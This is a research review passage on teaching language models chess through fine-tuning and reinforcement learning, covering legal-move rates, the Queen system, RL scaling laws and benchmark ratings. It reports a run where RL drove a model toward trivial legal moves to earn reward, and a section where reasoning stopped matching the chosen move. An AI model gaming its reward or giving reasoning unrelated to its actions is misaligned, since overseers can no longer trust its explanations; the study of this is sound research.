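SFT and reinforcement learning seem to have taught the model different things. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the model's share of top-three moves but barely improved its knowledge of how the pieces move. In a separate test where the model had to list all the legal moves of one piece, 51.9% of the moves it listed were correct after SFT and 52.6% after reinforcement learning.

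That knowledge was still unreliable without the list of legal moves. The model's rating was 1472 over 16 games played without the list. It won seven because its opponent failed to produce a legal move, and lost the other nine because it failed to produce one itself. The rating therefore measures how long each side could avoid an illegal move, and has little to do with playing strength.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues got better results without giving the model a list of legal moves. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose moves were legal only 8% of the time, and fine-tuned it on 120 million tokens, mostly positions paired with engine moves. This raised the share of legal moves to 54%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 98%. Hwang's closely related 7B model had learned nothing useful without such a list. The prompts and notation also differed, but the most important difference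 is probably the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

Hwang's team concluded that chess knowledge must come from pre-training. This result suggests that the model only needs to play legal moves fairly often before practice starts, and that fine-tuning after pre-training can teach it to do so.

Practice can also teach a model to play badly if its earlier training was poor. In another run, Dionisopoulos's team fine-tuned the model only on moves and reasoning from Llama 4 Maverick, a general language model. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of its moves that were legal from 34% to 82%, but the average quality of those legal moves fell almost to that of random play. More than half had become trivial, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook. Such moves are usually legal, so the model could get a modest reward without learning much chess.

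The team also looked for measurements that predict the result of reinforcement learning. Models scored higher after reinforcement learning if they had scored better after SFT, if more of the moves they mentioned in their reasoning were legal, or if another language model judged their reasoning to be better. All the runs used the same original model, so these measurements may not predict the result for other models.

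### How far the gains reach

After reinforcement learning, the best 7B model from Dionisopoulos's team scored higher on several tests than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that are legal | 8% | 54% | 98% | 94% |
| Average quality of legal moves (1 is best, 0 worst) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
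| Picking the best of five moves | 19% | 31% | 62% | 57% |
| Picking the worst of five moves | 21% | 31% | 64% | 79% |
| Listing a piece's legal moves (1 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Finding checkmate in unusual positions | 0% | 10.7% | 14.8% | 78.3% |

Move quality here is a score based on a move's rank among the legal moves. With thirty legal moves, a score of 0.83 corresponds to about the sixth best and 0.66 to about the eleventh. Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the average quality of the model's legal moves, but reinforcement learning raised it greatly.

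The practice covered the first five tests, but the larger model still won two of them. The larger model also won on the checkmates, which the practice didn't cover, by more than 60 points. The 7B model played poorly in full games against o3, and Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect that it had practised too few opening positions. The 7B model had become good at choosing moves in positions like those it trained on, which is a narrower skill than playing chess.

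Liu and colleagues checked whether chess training helped with anything else. Their model's score on the ZebraLogic puzzles rose from 25.9% to 48.0%. Its scores on contest mathematics, three programming tests and a reading test each changed by no more than two points.

Most of the improvement on ZebraLogic didn't depend on rewards for chess moves. When the team followed the chess SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics, the score still reached 42.4%, compared with only 28.0% without the chess SFT. The chess SFT clearly helped, but its examples contained reasoning by stronger models, so the model may have learned their general habits of reasoning as well as their chess.

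### Reasoning that does not match the move

Rewarding a model for good moves doesn't ensure that its written reasoning leads to those moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared two kinds of SFT data, each mixed with smaller amounts of other chess text. The first trained the model to answer a position immediately with Stockfish's best move. The second trained it to write out the best line of play for four to six moves, counting each side's moves separately, and then give the resulting change in the engine's evaluation.

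Both models improved greatly during reinforcement learning, and the one trained on single moves finished with slightly better move quality (0.82 against 0.75). But its reasoning often had little to do with the move it chose. In one example, it reasons about moving the king to f2 and making the rooks more active, then plays b2b3, which it hasn't mentioned.

To measure this, the team had gpt-oss-120b score the reasoning from 1 to 10 for usefulness, economy and agreement with the final move. Reinforcement learning lowered the average score from 5.0 to 2.2 for the model trained on single moves, and raised it from 4.9 to 5.1 for the one trained on lines. The gpt-oss-120b scores for agreement with the move correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers, which is good enough to show a large difference but not to grade single answers.

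The researchers suggest that the first model's move was already determined before it began to write its reasoning. SFT had trained it to produce a strong move directly from the board, so it could earn the reward whatever the reasoning contained. Since GRPO credits every token equally, it would have reinforced irrelevant reasoning along with the move. The other model had practised writing out replies and judging the final position, which are the steps of useful reasoning about a chess move. Replacing the reasoning with different text and checking whether the move changes would test this explanation directly.

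In both models, the share of legal moves among those mentioned in the reasoning rose from 48% to more than 80%, although the reward didn't depend on whether these moves were legal. A model can therefore write true statements about the board that don't affect which move it chooses.

The best model in the study trained on both kinds of data, first single moves and then lines, and it kept a reasoning score of 4.8. In this experiment, at least, the team didn't have to give up playing strength to get reasoning that matched the moves.

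### Making the model try other moves

Grading every move doesn't help if the model always tries the same one. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the solution in 8.9% of attempts at Zhang and colleagues' puzzle positions, and the 3B version in 5.7%. Choosing at random among thirty moves would give about 3%. Their method, Verbalized Action Masking (VAM), makes the model try other moves. Each prompt lists the allowed moves, and any answer outside the list is penalized. The model gives eight answers, and if none contains the engine's best move, a program removes the moves already tried from the list and samples eight more answers, for up to four rounds.

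Suppose the model captures the pawn 97% of the time and plays the rook move 0.1% of the time. The first group of eight has a 78% chance of containing only captures. The program then takes the capture off the list. If the model divides the freed probability among the remaining moves in proportion to their original probabilities, the rook move rises to 3.3%, and the next group has a 24% chance of including it.

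This procedure has a weakness. The first group contains only captures and the second contains none, so neither provides a comparison between the capture and the rook move. The model has to apply what it learns from the shortened list when the capture is available again.

VAM apparently helps to a useful extent. With the same number of rollouts, it led to higher puzzle scores than plain GRPO for both model sizes, and the 3B model trained with VAM scored higher than the 7B model trained without it. The scores were based only on the first move of each puzzle, so they aren't comparable with those from Hwang's team. In full games against Stockfish at its lowest skill level, the models trained with VAM also made moves that weakened their positions less on average, as measured by a stronger version of the engine.

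The source of the practice positions also mattered. Models trained on a fixed set of positions did better on puzzles, while models trained on positions from games against Stockfish did better in full games. This would be expected if playing well depends partly on handling the situations that one's own moves create. The VAM models in the full-game comparison had practised on positions from games, so some of their lead may come from those positions rather than from the forced variety.

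### Learning from its own analysis

The largest gain came from practice that used no policy gradients. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a system that joins SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, to a much smaller network from the Leela Chess Zero project. The chess network plays at a nearly superhuman level even without search. Extra layers let the language model use the chess network's internal activity as it writes each word.

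The team first trained the model on program-generated questions about which piece stood on a square, which captures were possible, and what the answers would be after up to eight further moves. Only the connecting layers and a few new tokens for pieces and squares changed during this stage. By the end, the model answered between 96% and almost 100% of each type of question correctly. The team then fine-tuned it on about 8,400 chess analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol, a general OpenAI model. The fine-tuned model was rated 1782 on a scale tied to Lichess ratings.

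Seven rounds of practice followed. In each round, the model suggested three moves in a position and analysed the position after each one. A second language model combined the three analyses into an explanation of why one move was better than the other two. The model then trained on these explanations with ordinary SFT.

In the running example, a model that rates the pawn capture highly would have to analyse the position after the capture, where the refutation is easier to see. The combined explanation would favour the rook move, and training would teach the model to choose that move from the start. AlphaZero's network learned from its own search in a similar way.

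Unlike AlphaZero, Queen learned from a much stronger player, Stockfish. When all three suggested moves were poor, the program replaced the worst with Stockfish's best move. It discarded explanations that, according to Stockfish, didn't improve on the model's original line of play. If the model misjudged one of the three resulting positions, the program started again from that position. Training therefore concentrated on positions that the model misjudged but whose consequences it could already judge one move later, much like the "edge of competence" in the arithmetic experiments.

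The rating rose from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346 and 2539, fell to 2434, then rose to 2559 and finally 2697. The median grandmaster on Lichess has a blitz rating of 2730. Each rating in the series comes from 32 games against eight engines, so chance could easily move it by 100 points and may explain the single drop. The overall rise of 915 points is far too large to be due to chance.

The analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol were not essential. In another version, the team replaced them with explanations that a program assembled from Stockfish's search and fixed phrases. The model in that version rose from 2115 to 2497 after three rounds.

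Bhaskar and colleagues found that the language model did much worse when they removed either the chess network or the questions about the board. They tested the models before the rounds of practice. In place of the network, one model received a written list of every piece and its square, and trained on the same questions. It lost all 32 games, and its first move avoided a serious mistake in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the full model. With the network but without the questions, the model also lost every game and scored 1.3% on the puzzles. The language model therefore had to learn how to read the information it was given.

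These tests show that both parts were necessary for a good start. They don't show whether seven rounds of practice could have made up for the weaker models' poor start, because generating the training data would have taken too many resources.

They also make the rise to 2697 harder to interpret. The chess network could already play very well before Queen's training began, so the rounds of practice may mainly have elicited that skill by teaching the language model to use the network better. To see whether Queen merely copied the network's moves, the team took 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. Queen chose the network's top move 46% of the time and a move outside its top five 15% of the time. This shows that Queen doesn't copy every move, but choosing a different one matters little when several are almost equally good. Positions with only one good move would be a better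 test.

Queen's explanations improved less than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly, and gave its own explanations 3.61. The researchers note that Queen can't learn to describe patterns it has never seen described, and that combining several analyses can pass on their errors.

### Whether practice is necessary

The claim that a language model must practise chess to play it well is too strong, at least up to the level of a good club player. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays well without any known practice, and Hwang and colleagues mention ChessLLM, which reached a rating of 1788 after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of complete games.

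Practice looks better than SFT when both use the same positions. Hwang's graded rewards led to higher puzzle scores than SFT on the solutions. In the VAM experiments, plain GRPO beat SFT on the model's own correct answers by a wide margin in both puzzles and full games. But in both cases, SFT showed the model only one good move per position. The network of Ruoss and colleagues, trained on a value for every legal move, became far stronger without any practice. These models may have needed information about the alternative moves rather than practice itself. Practice with an engine can provide that information, but less completely than a value for every legal move, because eight rollouts can try at most eight moves in a position that has thirty.

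But engine labels don't teach a model to reason in words about a position, and they cover only the positions that someone chose to label. Practice has a clearer advantage in both respects. Queen's rounds produced written analysis that considered the opponent's replies, and training on positions from games helped the VAM models in full games.

In all the successful runs, the model could identify the position and the legal moves before practice began, using a list in the prompt, fine-tuning on engine data, or an attached chess network. The teams then used an engine much stronger than the model to evaluate individual moves, rather than relying on the results of whole games as AlphaZero did. Liu and colleagues considered self-play but could not carry out the long training runs, and they reasoned that Stockfish's evaluation of a move already takes later moves into account. It is still unknown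 whether a language model that can follow the rules could become strong by learning only from wins and losses.

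## Whether reinforcement learning finds moves the model hardly considered

Nobody outside Alibaba and Meta knows how much chess was in the pre-training data for Qwen and Llama, so it is hard to say how much of their improvement in chess came from practice. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training models only on chess. They chose every game the models were pre-trained on, varied pre-training and reinforcement learning separately, and measured the probability of each legal move before and after practice. They conclude that reinforcement learning sharpens the existing distribution over moves and, on hard puzzles, also raises the probability of correct moves that were very unlikely before.

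### Every stage in chess moves

The pre-training corpus has 54 billion tokens of blitz and rapid games from Lichess, with average player ratings from 800 to 3000. Each move takes four tokens, which give the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check or castling. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. The team removed every game that contained a position from the puzzles used later, then pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters.

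Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reason before moving by writing out chess moves instead of words. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pre-trained 200M model generated eight first moves and an average of eight continuations of each. A program merged these lines into a tree and wrote it out branch by branch. A verifier such as Stockfish picked the best line, which the program added as the answer. Models of every size trained on this material, so the smaller ones learned from a stronger model.

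Reinforcement learning used GRPO on 62,300 other puzzles, with eight rollouts per puzzle. About 70% of the puzzles came from the two easiest of five difficulty bands. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise. The prompt contained the moves of the game so far but no list of legal moves, so these models, unlike those of Hwang and colleagues, couldn't pick out a checkmate by its symbol.

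The test set has 1,480 puzzles, grouped into bands by rating. The easiest band is rated 800 to 1200 and the hardest above 2400. The models rarely solved the hardest puzzles, so the overall scores exclude them.

The lab's model page, pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, lists scores after SFT but before reinforcement learning. The effect of pre-training is clear at two of the model sizes.

| Parameters | Pre-training tokens | pass@1 | pass@16 |
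|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.53 billion | 3.0% | 21.4% |
| 20 million | 5.3 billion | 7.0% | 37.3% |
| 20 million | 53 billion | 10.6% | 49.8% |
| 200 million | 0.53 billion | 16.8% | 56.0% |
| 200 million | 5.3 billion | 30.3% | 73.9% |
| 200 million | 53 billion | 36.5% | 81.0% |

In every row, sixteen attempts solve at least twice as many puzzles as one attempt. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise pass@1 substantially just by making occasional successes reliable.

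The models also started practice somewhat weaker than they needed to be. SFT on written-out lines gave a lower pass@1 than SFT on the solution moves alone, although it gave a higher pass@16. SFT also left out an intended adjustment for handling longer texts, and including it improved the scores, especially for small models. Some of the later gain in pass@1 may have made up for these handicaps.

### A formula for the score after practice

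The team ran reinforcement learning from 36 starting points, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and different amounts of pre-training. On puzzles rated 1600 to 2400, pass@1 rose by roughly the same amount each time a run's reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold. One formula, which the team calls a joint scaling law, summarises all the runs:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

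R is pass@1 after reinforcement learning. L is the model's loss on unseen human games after pre-training. N is the model's number of parameters, and T is its number of pre-training tokens. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, in arithmetic operations, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations, near the top of the range the team tried.

When C equals C_ref, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the score a model reaches with 10²⁰ operations of practice. The fitted curve is

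f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 e^(−12.85 L)

A loss of 0.50 gives a score of 24%, and a loss of 0.45 gives 43%. A slightly better predictor of human moves therefore becomes a much better puzzle solver after practice. The curves fitted to predict score from loss accounted for 98% of the variation between runs at the reference amount, compared with 70% before reinforcement learning.

The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in practice. If g is 5 points and f(L) is 43%, the formula predicts 38% with 10¹⁹ operations and 33% with 10¹⁸. Li and colleagues model g as a constant plus separate terms for log₁₀ T and log₁₀ N. In four refits, each leaving out one model size, ten times as many pre-training tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to g, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

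The team tested the formula by predicting each run from the other 35. The typical error was about 2 percentage points, or 1 point when the formula used the model's actual loss instead of an estimate. When the team predicted all the 680M models from only the smaller ones, the error rose to almost 5 points, so predictions for much larger models would be risky. Outsiders can recheck part of this work with Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models*, which includes 680 checkpoints from 28 runs but omits the 200M models pre-trained on more than 5.3 billion tokens.

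The relationship between pre-training and g needs careful interpretation because, over a long enough run, pass@1 follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. A poorly pre-trained model may seem to learn slowly because it is still near the bottom. On the easiest puzzles, the largest models gained little because they were already near the top. More pre-training may therefore speed up practice partly by starting the model on a steeper part of the curve.

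Pre-training also seems to affect the ceiling that the curve approaches. Only the 20M runs lasted long enough for the team to estimate it. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with a lower pre-training loss. If these estimates are right, the worst-prepared 20M model would never catch up with the best, however much of the same practice it got.

After SFT, the loss predicted pass@16 even better than it predicted pass@1. This suggests that a lower loss did not come with poor coverage here, although in theory it can.

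### Dividing compute between the stages

Pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning takes about ten, because the model generates the rollout, a reference copy evaluates it, and the update takes as many operations as in pre-training. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer has to choose between a better starting model and more practice.

For the 20M model, the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning in the best runs rose from 5% with small budgets to 32% with large ones. With small budgets, the model was too weak to benefit much from practice, so pre-training on more games helped more. As the budget grew, additional games improved it less and less. The formula gives a similar trend across model sizes, from about 20% at the point where a 50M model becomes the best choice to 28% for a 680M model. The predicted score changes little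 near the best split, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

These shares apply to a single attempt per puzzle. With sixteen attempts, the 20M model improved sharply early in reinforcement learning and slowly afterwards, but the larger models hardly improved and sometimes became slightly worse. More pre-training often raised the sixteen-attempt success rate more than using the same compute for reinforcement learning. This agrees with the result Li and colleagues cite from Yue's team, although that team used hundreds of attempts.

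### Tracking every legal move

To see what changed while pass@16 stayed flat, the team studied a 50M-parameter model pre-trained on 4.6 billion tokens. After SFT, it solved 18.4% of puzzles with one attempt and 60.9% with sixteen, according to pavelslab-nyu. For each test position, the team sampled 128 written analyses, calculated the probability of every legal move after each one, and averaged each move's probability across the analyses.

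If reinforcement learning only sharpened these probabilities, each new probability would be the old one raised to a power α and rescaled, the same operation that Karan and Du applied to complete answers. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the best-fitting α was 1.35, so the probabilities had become sharper on average. But this sharpening accounted for only 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities.

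The fit improves a good deal if each position has its own α. Sharpening then explains 49% of the change in the median position, more than 93% in a quarter of positions, and less than 8% in another quarter. The results therefore rule out uniform sharpening much more clearly than sharpening that varies by position.

However, no value of α above zero can change the order of the moves. A move in tenth place stays in tenth place. Li and colleagues therefore looked at whether the correct move entered the model's top three, and describe three main changes:

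- The correct move was already in the top three and became more likely. This was the usual change on easy puzzles.
- The correct move started below 5% and outside the top three, then entered it. The team calls this "tail discovery", and it became more common on harder puzzles.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's original favourite, a wrong move, became more likely. This also became more common on harder puzzles.

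In one puzzle from the hardest band, the pre-trained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the solution. SFT spread the probability over many moves but left the solution's probability low. Reinforcement learning made the solution the most likely move, though a different wrong move kept a substantial share.

The model never practised on these test puzzles, so any correct move that rose from the tail did so because of something the model learned elsewhere. This is good evidence that practice taught it more than the answers to particular positions. Wrong moves that rose also did so because of what it learned elsewhere. For example, a model that learns from easy puzzles to prefer checks and captures may also prefer them where they fail.

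The mixture of changes can also explain why pass@16 stayed flat. As in the earlier example of two problems, practice can lead the model to find one solution reliably but almost never find another that it used to find occasionally.

### How rare the discovered moves were

A threshold of 5% is high for chess. In a position with thirty legal moves, a model choosing uniformly at random gives each one 3.3%, so a correct move can count as part of the tail even when the model gives it the same probability as every other move. A move can also count as a discovery after a small change, such as rising from fourth place at 4.5% to third at 6%.

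Some of the moves discovered during practice may also have been ones that pre-training had already favoured. The comparison starts from the model after SFT, and SFT had flattened the pre-trained model's preferences on average, with a best α of 0.57. A favoured move could therefore have fallen below 5% during SFT and risen again during practice.

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning sharpened the distribution over complete answers, including the analysis. As the earlier comparison of power sampling with low temperature showed, this favours a move reached by one highly probable line of analysis over a move reached by many improbable ones. It can therefore change how the moves rank by probability, which sharpening the distribution over moves alone cannot do.

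Sharpening can also strengthen a wrong move. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses this by comparing the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Further sharpening helps when the average is higher for correct answers and does harm when it is higher for incorrect ones. Applying power sampling to the chess model before reinforcement learning would show how many of the moves that reinforcement learning seems to discover can be produced by sharpening alone.

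Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, would classify many of these changes as elicitation. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviour it can produce within a practical budget of sampling, search and training. If training makes a rare but reachable answer common, they call it "tail reweighting", however large the gain. Training creates an ability only if it makes a previously unreachable answer reachable, such as one that requires a series of unlikely steps.

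In the chess runs, how far a correct move's probability could rise was limited mainly by how often the model tried the move, and hardly at all by the KL penalty. The paper's formula implies that a correct move starting at 0.1% probability can overtake a wrong one starting at 95% with any penalty coefficient below about 0.146, and the runs used 0.001.

The "tail discovery" category includes both moves that start at 3%, which this definition treats as already within reach, and moves that start at one in a million, which it does not. Even the team's measurements would not reliably distinguish some of the rarer cases, because if only one analysis in 200 leads to a move, a sample of 128 will miss it 53% of the time.

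### How many successes a rare choice needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how rarely a model can make a choice at first and still learn it through reinforcement learning. It used small models trained on text puzzles, which are simpler than chess. In one example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. After the key has failed twice, switching tools is more likely to work.

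Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in one of 23 such decisions in the pre-training games, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in one of 232 or less often. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning cut the switch's remaining probability by between a quarter and a half, because using the key was still rewarded.

The team could predict before training how likely a run was to succeed by calculating the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch; with 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten. When the team gave the one-in-232 models four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, so the earlier failures came from too little training rather than a limit of the method.

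In runs that succeeded, the model usually learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test. In one run, it became 93 percentage points more likely to switch for an obstacle on which it had never tried switching during reinforcement learning. Similar generalization could explain the chess results. A queen sacrifice may be unlikely in each position, but if it succeeds now and then across thousands of puzzles, the model can learn the general pattern and use it in a new position.

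The same arithmetic shows why it matters how rarely the model plays a move. The chess runs used 256 puzzles per step. Suppose one puzzle in twenty calls for a certain kind of sacrifice. If the model plays it 1% of the time, about one group per step will contain a success. If the model plays it 0.01% of the time, a success will come about once in 100 steps. The threshold of 35 comes from the key-and-chest game and is probably different in chess, but the model would still get about a hundred times more successful practice in the first case than in the second.

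### A wider search, but not a deeper one

Because the chess models reason in moves, a program can turn each analysis into a tree and measure it. Li and colleagues did this for a 20M and a 50M model. During reinforcement learning, both models considered more alternatives, but their longest lines stayed about the same length or got slightly shorter. The moves in the analyses improved, especially the model's own. The models also became more likely to include the correct move in their analyses and to choose the best of the moves they had considered.

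They remained poor at following a solution several moves ahead. Even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50M model's analyses contained a line whose first four moves were right, counting each side's moves separately.

The training may have done little to encourage the models to look further ahead. The SFT examples started from eight different first moves but followed each line for only about five moves on average. During practice, the program supplied the opponent's reply after every correct move, so a model could sometimes solve a long puzzle without foreseeing all of it. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning can teach deep search when the examples contain it and the reward depends on it.

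Practice narrowed the model's choice of move much more than it narrowed the analysis. For the 50M model, the entropy of the move probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, fell by about half, while the entropy of the tokens in the analysis fell by 8%.

### The same pattern in mathematics

To see whether the formula applies outside chess, the team pre-trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints, the earliest after 10 billion tokens, and trained each with the same SFT on worked solutions, followed by GRPO on about 25,000 problems. As in chess, checkpoints with lower pre-training loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those with more pre-training improved faster.

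This supports the general form of the formula, but not its chess coefficients. Because the experiment used only one model size, it can't separate the effect of pre-training tokens from that of model size. It also measured only pass@1, so it doesn't show whether practice made rare solutions more likely in mathematics, as it did in chess. A proof, unlike a chess position, has no short list of legal moves whose probabilities a researcher can track.

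### What move-only models leave out

The chess results partly support both sides of the wider dispute. Pre-training largely determined how well the models played after practice, most changes on easy puzzles strengthened moves to which the model already gave high probability, and the larger models, given sixteen attempts, solved hardly any more puzzles than before practice. Those results favour the view that reinforcement learning sharpens existing move probabilities. But in positions the model had never practised, some unlikely moves rose into the top three, which sharpening alone could not have caused. That suggests learning, even if the model could have found many of those moves before practice.

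This is harder to apply to a general language model, because the chess models spent all their pre-training on chess, the task they later practised, so their loss measured how well they predicted chess moves. A general model's loss also covers recipes, news and code, so it could fall a long way without the model learning any chess.

The chess models also never had to connect words to a board. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a general model's moves, but its written reasoning sometimes stopped matching them. An analysis made only of moves can include bad moves, but it can't misdescribe the position in words.

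The chess models always read positions as the same four-token moves, so their results also can't show whether a change of format would make them play worse. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained general models with GRPO on a board game and showed them the same positions in different ways. The best model chose well 73% of the time when the prompt described the board in ordinary language, but only 44% when it drew the board with text characters.

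Puzzles are also easier than whole games in one respect, because each has a winning continuation and the model can learn to expect one. In a game, a player first has to notice that a position contains a tactic, and in most positions several quiet moves are about equally good. Li and colleagues didn't test whether practice on puzzles made their models stronger in whole games.

The formula does suggest a way to examine why general models improve so little with chess practice. Hwang and colleagues blamed their models' plateau on weak chess knowledge from pre-training, but did not measure that knowledge directly. A researcher could measure how well each general model predicts the moves of unseen games, give all the models the same practice, and check whether the better predictors end up stronger at chess. The comparison would have to use the loss per move rather than per token, because different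 models split chess notation into tokens differently.

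## Whether general reasoning training carries over to chess

The small general models that researchers trained on chess needed a lot of help before they could choose sensible moves. Large commercial models now play like strong club players, although their developers present them as general reasoners. These models may be applying reasoning habits learned from mathematics and code to chess, or some developers may have put extra chess into the training. Only the first explanation would mean that a model can become strong without chess practice or extra chess data.

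### From random opponents to club strength

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, had 44 models play 30 games each as Black against a program that chose legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the other 29 won 0.7%. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 of its games.

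The models without reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by repeatedly failing to give a valid action. But following the instructions wasn't enough to win. GPT-4o never lost that way, yet in 30 games against a player that moved at random, it managed only one checkmate and drew 90% of the games, mostly by reaching the limit of 100 moves a side. According to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues these tests, most models could barely compete with the random player in 2024, while the better reasoning models of 2025 mastered both the instructions and the play.

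In August 2025, Google and Kaggle opened Game Arena, a platform where models play each other, with a knockout chess tournament for eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Google's announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, acknowledged that Stockfish would beat every leading language model. The Spectator's *LLM chess* called the play in a tournament of this kind woeful, though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. Almost all of the games began with the Sicilian Defence, a much-discussed opening, and the serious errors came later, as one would expect from models that know openings from reading.

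By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings on Game Arena. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes their improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models as significant. The public table of Lichess-scale ratings that includes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct shows how much play had changed by November 2026.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Rating | 95% range | Games |
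|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-4-carbon | Medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| gpt-6-astra | High | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| claude-fable-5.2 | High | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| o3 | Not stated | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |

By the Elo formula, gemini-4-carbon would score about 99% against o3, which won the tournament fifteen months earlier. Its lead over gpt-6-astra is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. gpt-6-astra's lead over claude-fable-5.2 is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

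The top rating may be somewhat too high, because it comes from 13 games and is the highest of the ratings for three effort settings. The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be an overestimate. The table's maker also expects language models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a recurring weakness.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Many models can either answer immediately or reason first. Comparing the two modes of one model holds its training constant. The Lichess-scale table lists several models in both modes.

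| Model | Rating without reasoning | Games | Rating with reasoning | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 220 | 54 | 1085 | 22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 487 | 59 | 1430 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 | 68 | 1072 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 172 | 8 | 1148 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 | 30 | 1010 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107 | 201 | 157 | 6 |

Reasoning added 976 points for GPT-5.4 and 427 for GPT-5.2. The error ranges of the two modes don't overlap for either model.

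Part of the gain comes from avoiding illegal moves. GPT-5.4's rating of 172 without reasoning is below the random player's 400, so it must partly reflect forfeited games. With reasoning, the share of its moves that were legal at the first attempt rose from 93.2% to 99.7%.

OpenAI's o4-mini also played better moves at higher reasoning effort. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The model blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. It found Stockfish's best move 10.8% of the time at low effort and 19.5% at medium. Adding more copies of the model helped less than raising the effort. When three or five copies at low effort suggested moves and another at medium effort decided, the result was about as good as one copy at medium effort.

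More reasoning can greatly improve a model's chess rating or fail to improve it. In the Lichess-scale table, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at medium effort (34 games) and 1963 at high effort (51 games). GPT-5.5 is rated 523 at low effort and 378 at high effort.

In the running example, a model that reasons can write out the reply to the pawn capture, find that the capture loses, and choose the rook move. But it has to track the position correctly along the way. If it has a 95% chance of updating the board correctly after each move, counting each side's moves separately, it will get a line of three moves right 86% of the time. At 70%, that falls to 34%. It also has to judge the final position, which takes some knowledge of chess.

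DeepSeek-R1 is the closest thing to a test of reasoning training without chess practice, because DeepSeek reported that the model's reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics, programming, science and logic. In *LLM Chess*, R1 won 23.3% of its games against the random player and lost 60% by failing to give a valid action. It did much better than the average model without reasoning but far worse than o3. Training on other subjects may have helped R1 somewhat, but it didn't make R1 a competent player.

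Models can also reach club strength without reasoning. The 2023 completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the highest rated of the models that don't reason. Its rating is almost 1,000 points above that of GPT-5.2 without reasoning and more than 500 points above that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

### Illegal moves

*ChessBench* (2026), an article by the language model Claude about the results of a benchmark of the same name, attributes the models' weak play mainly to losing track of the board. It measures this with coherence, which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games included an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810 and o3 scored 0.716.

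The article's main evidence is a test in which giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. Working out the legal moves was clearly a large part of the difficulty. However, a program that picked from the list at random would score 100%, so the 27% of moves that were still illegal must have another cause, such as failing to follow the instructions. The 8% also depends heavily on the test's format. In the Lichess-scale table, every version of Claude Opus plays a legal move on the first attempt at least 85% of the time.

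A list of legal moves doesn't help every model. When Kolasani and colleagues took away the option to ask for one, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player fell from 61.7% to 36.7%. But o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. (These scores count a draw as half a win.)

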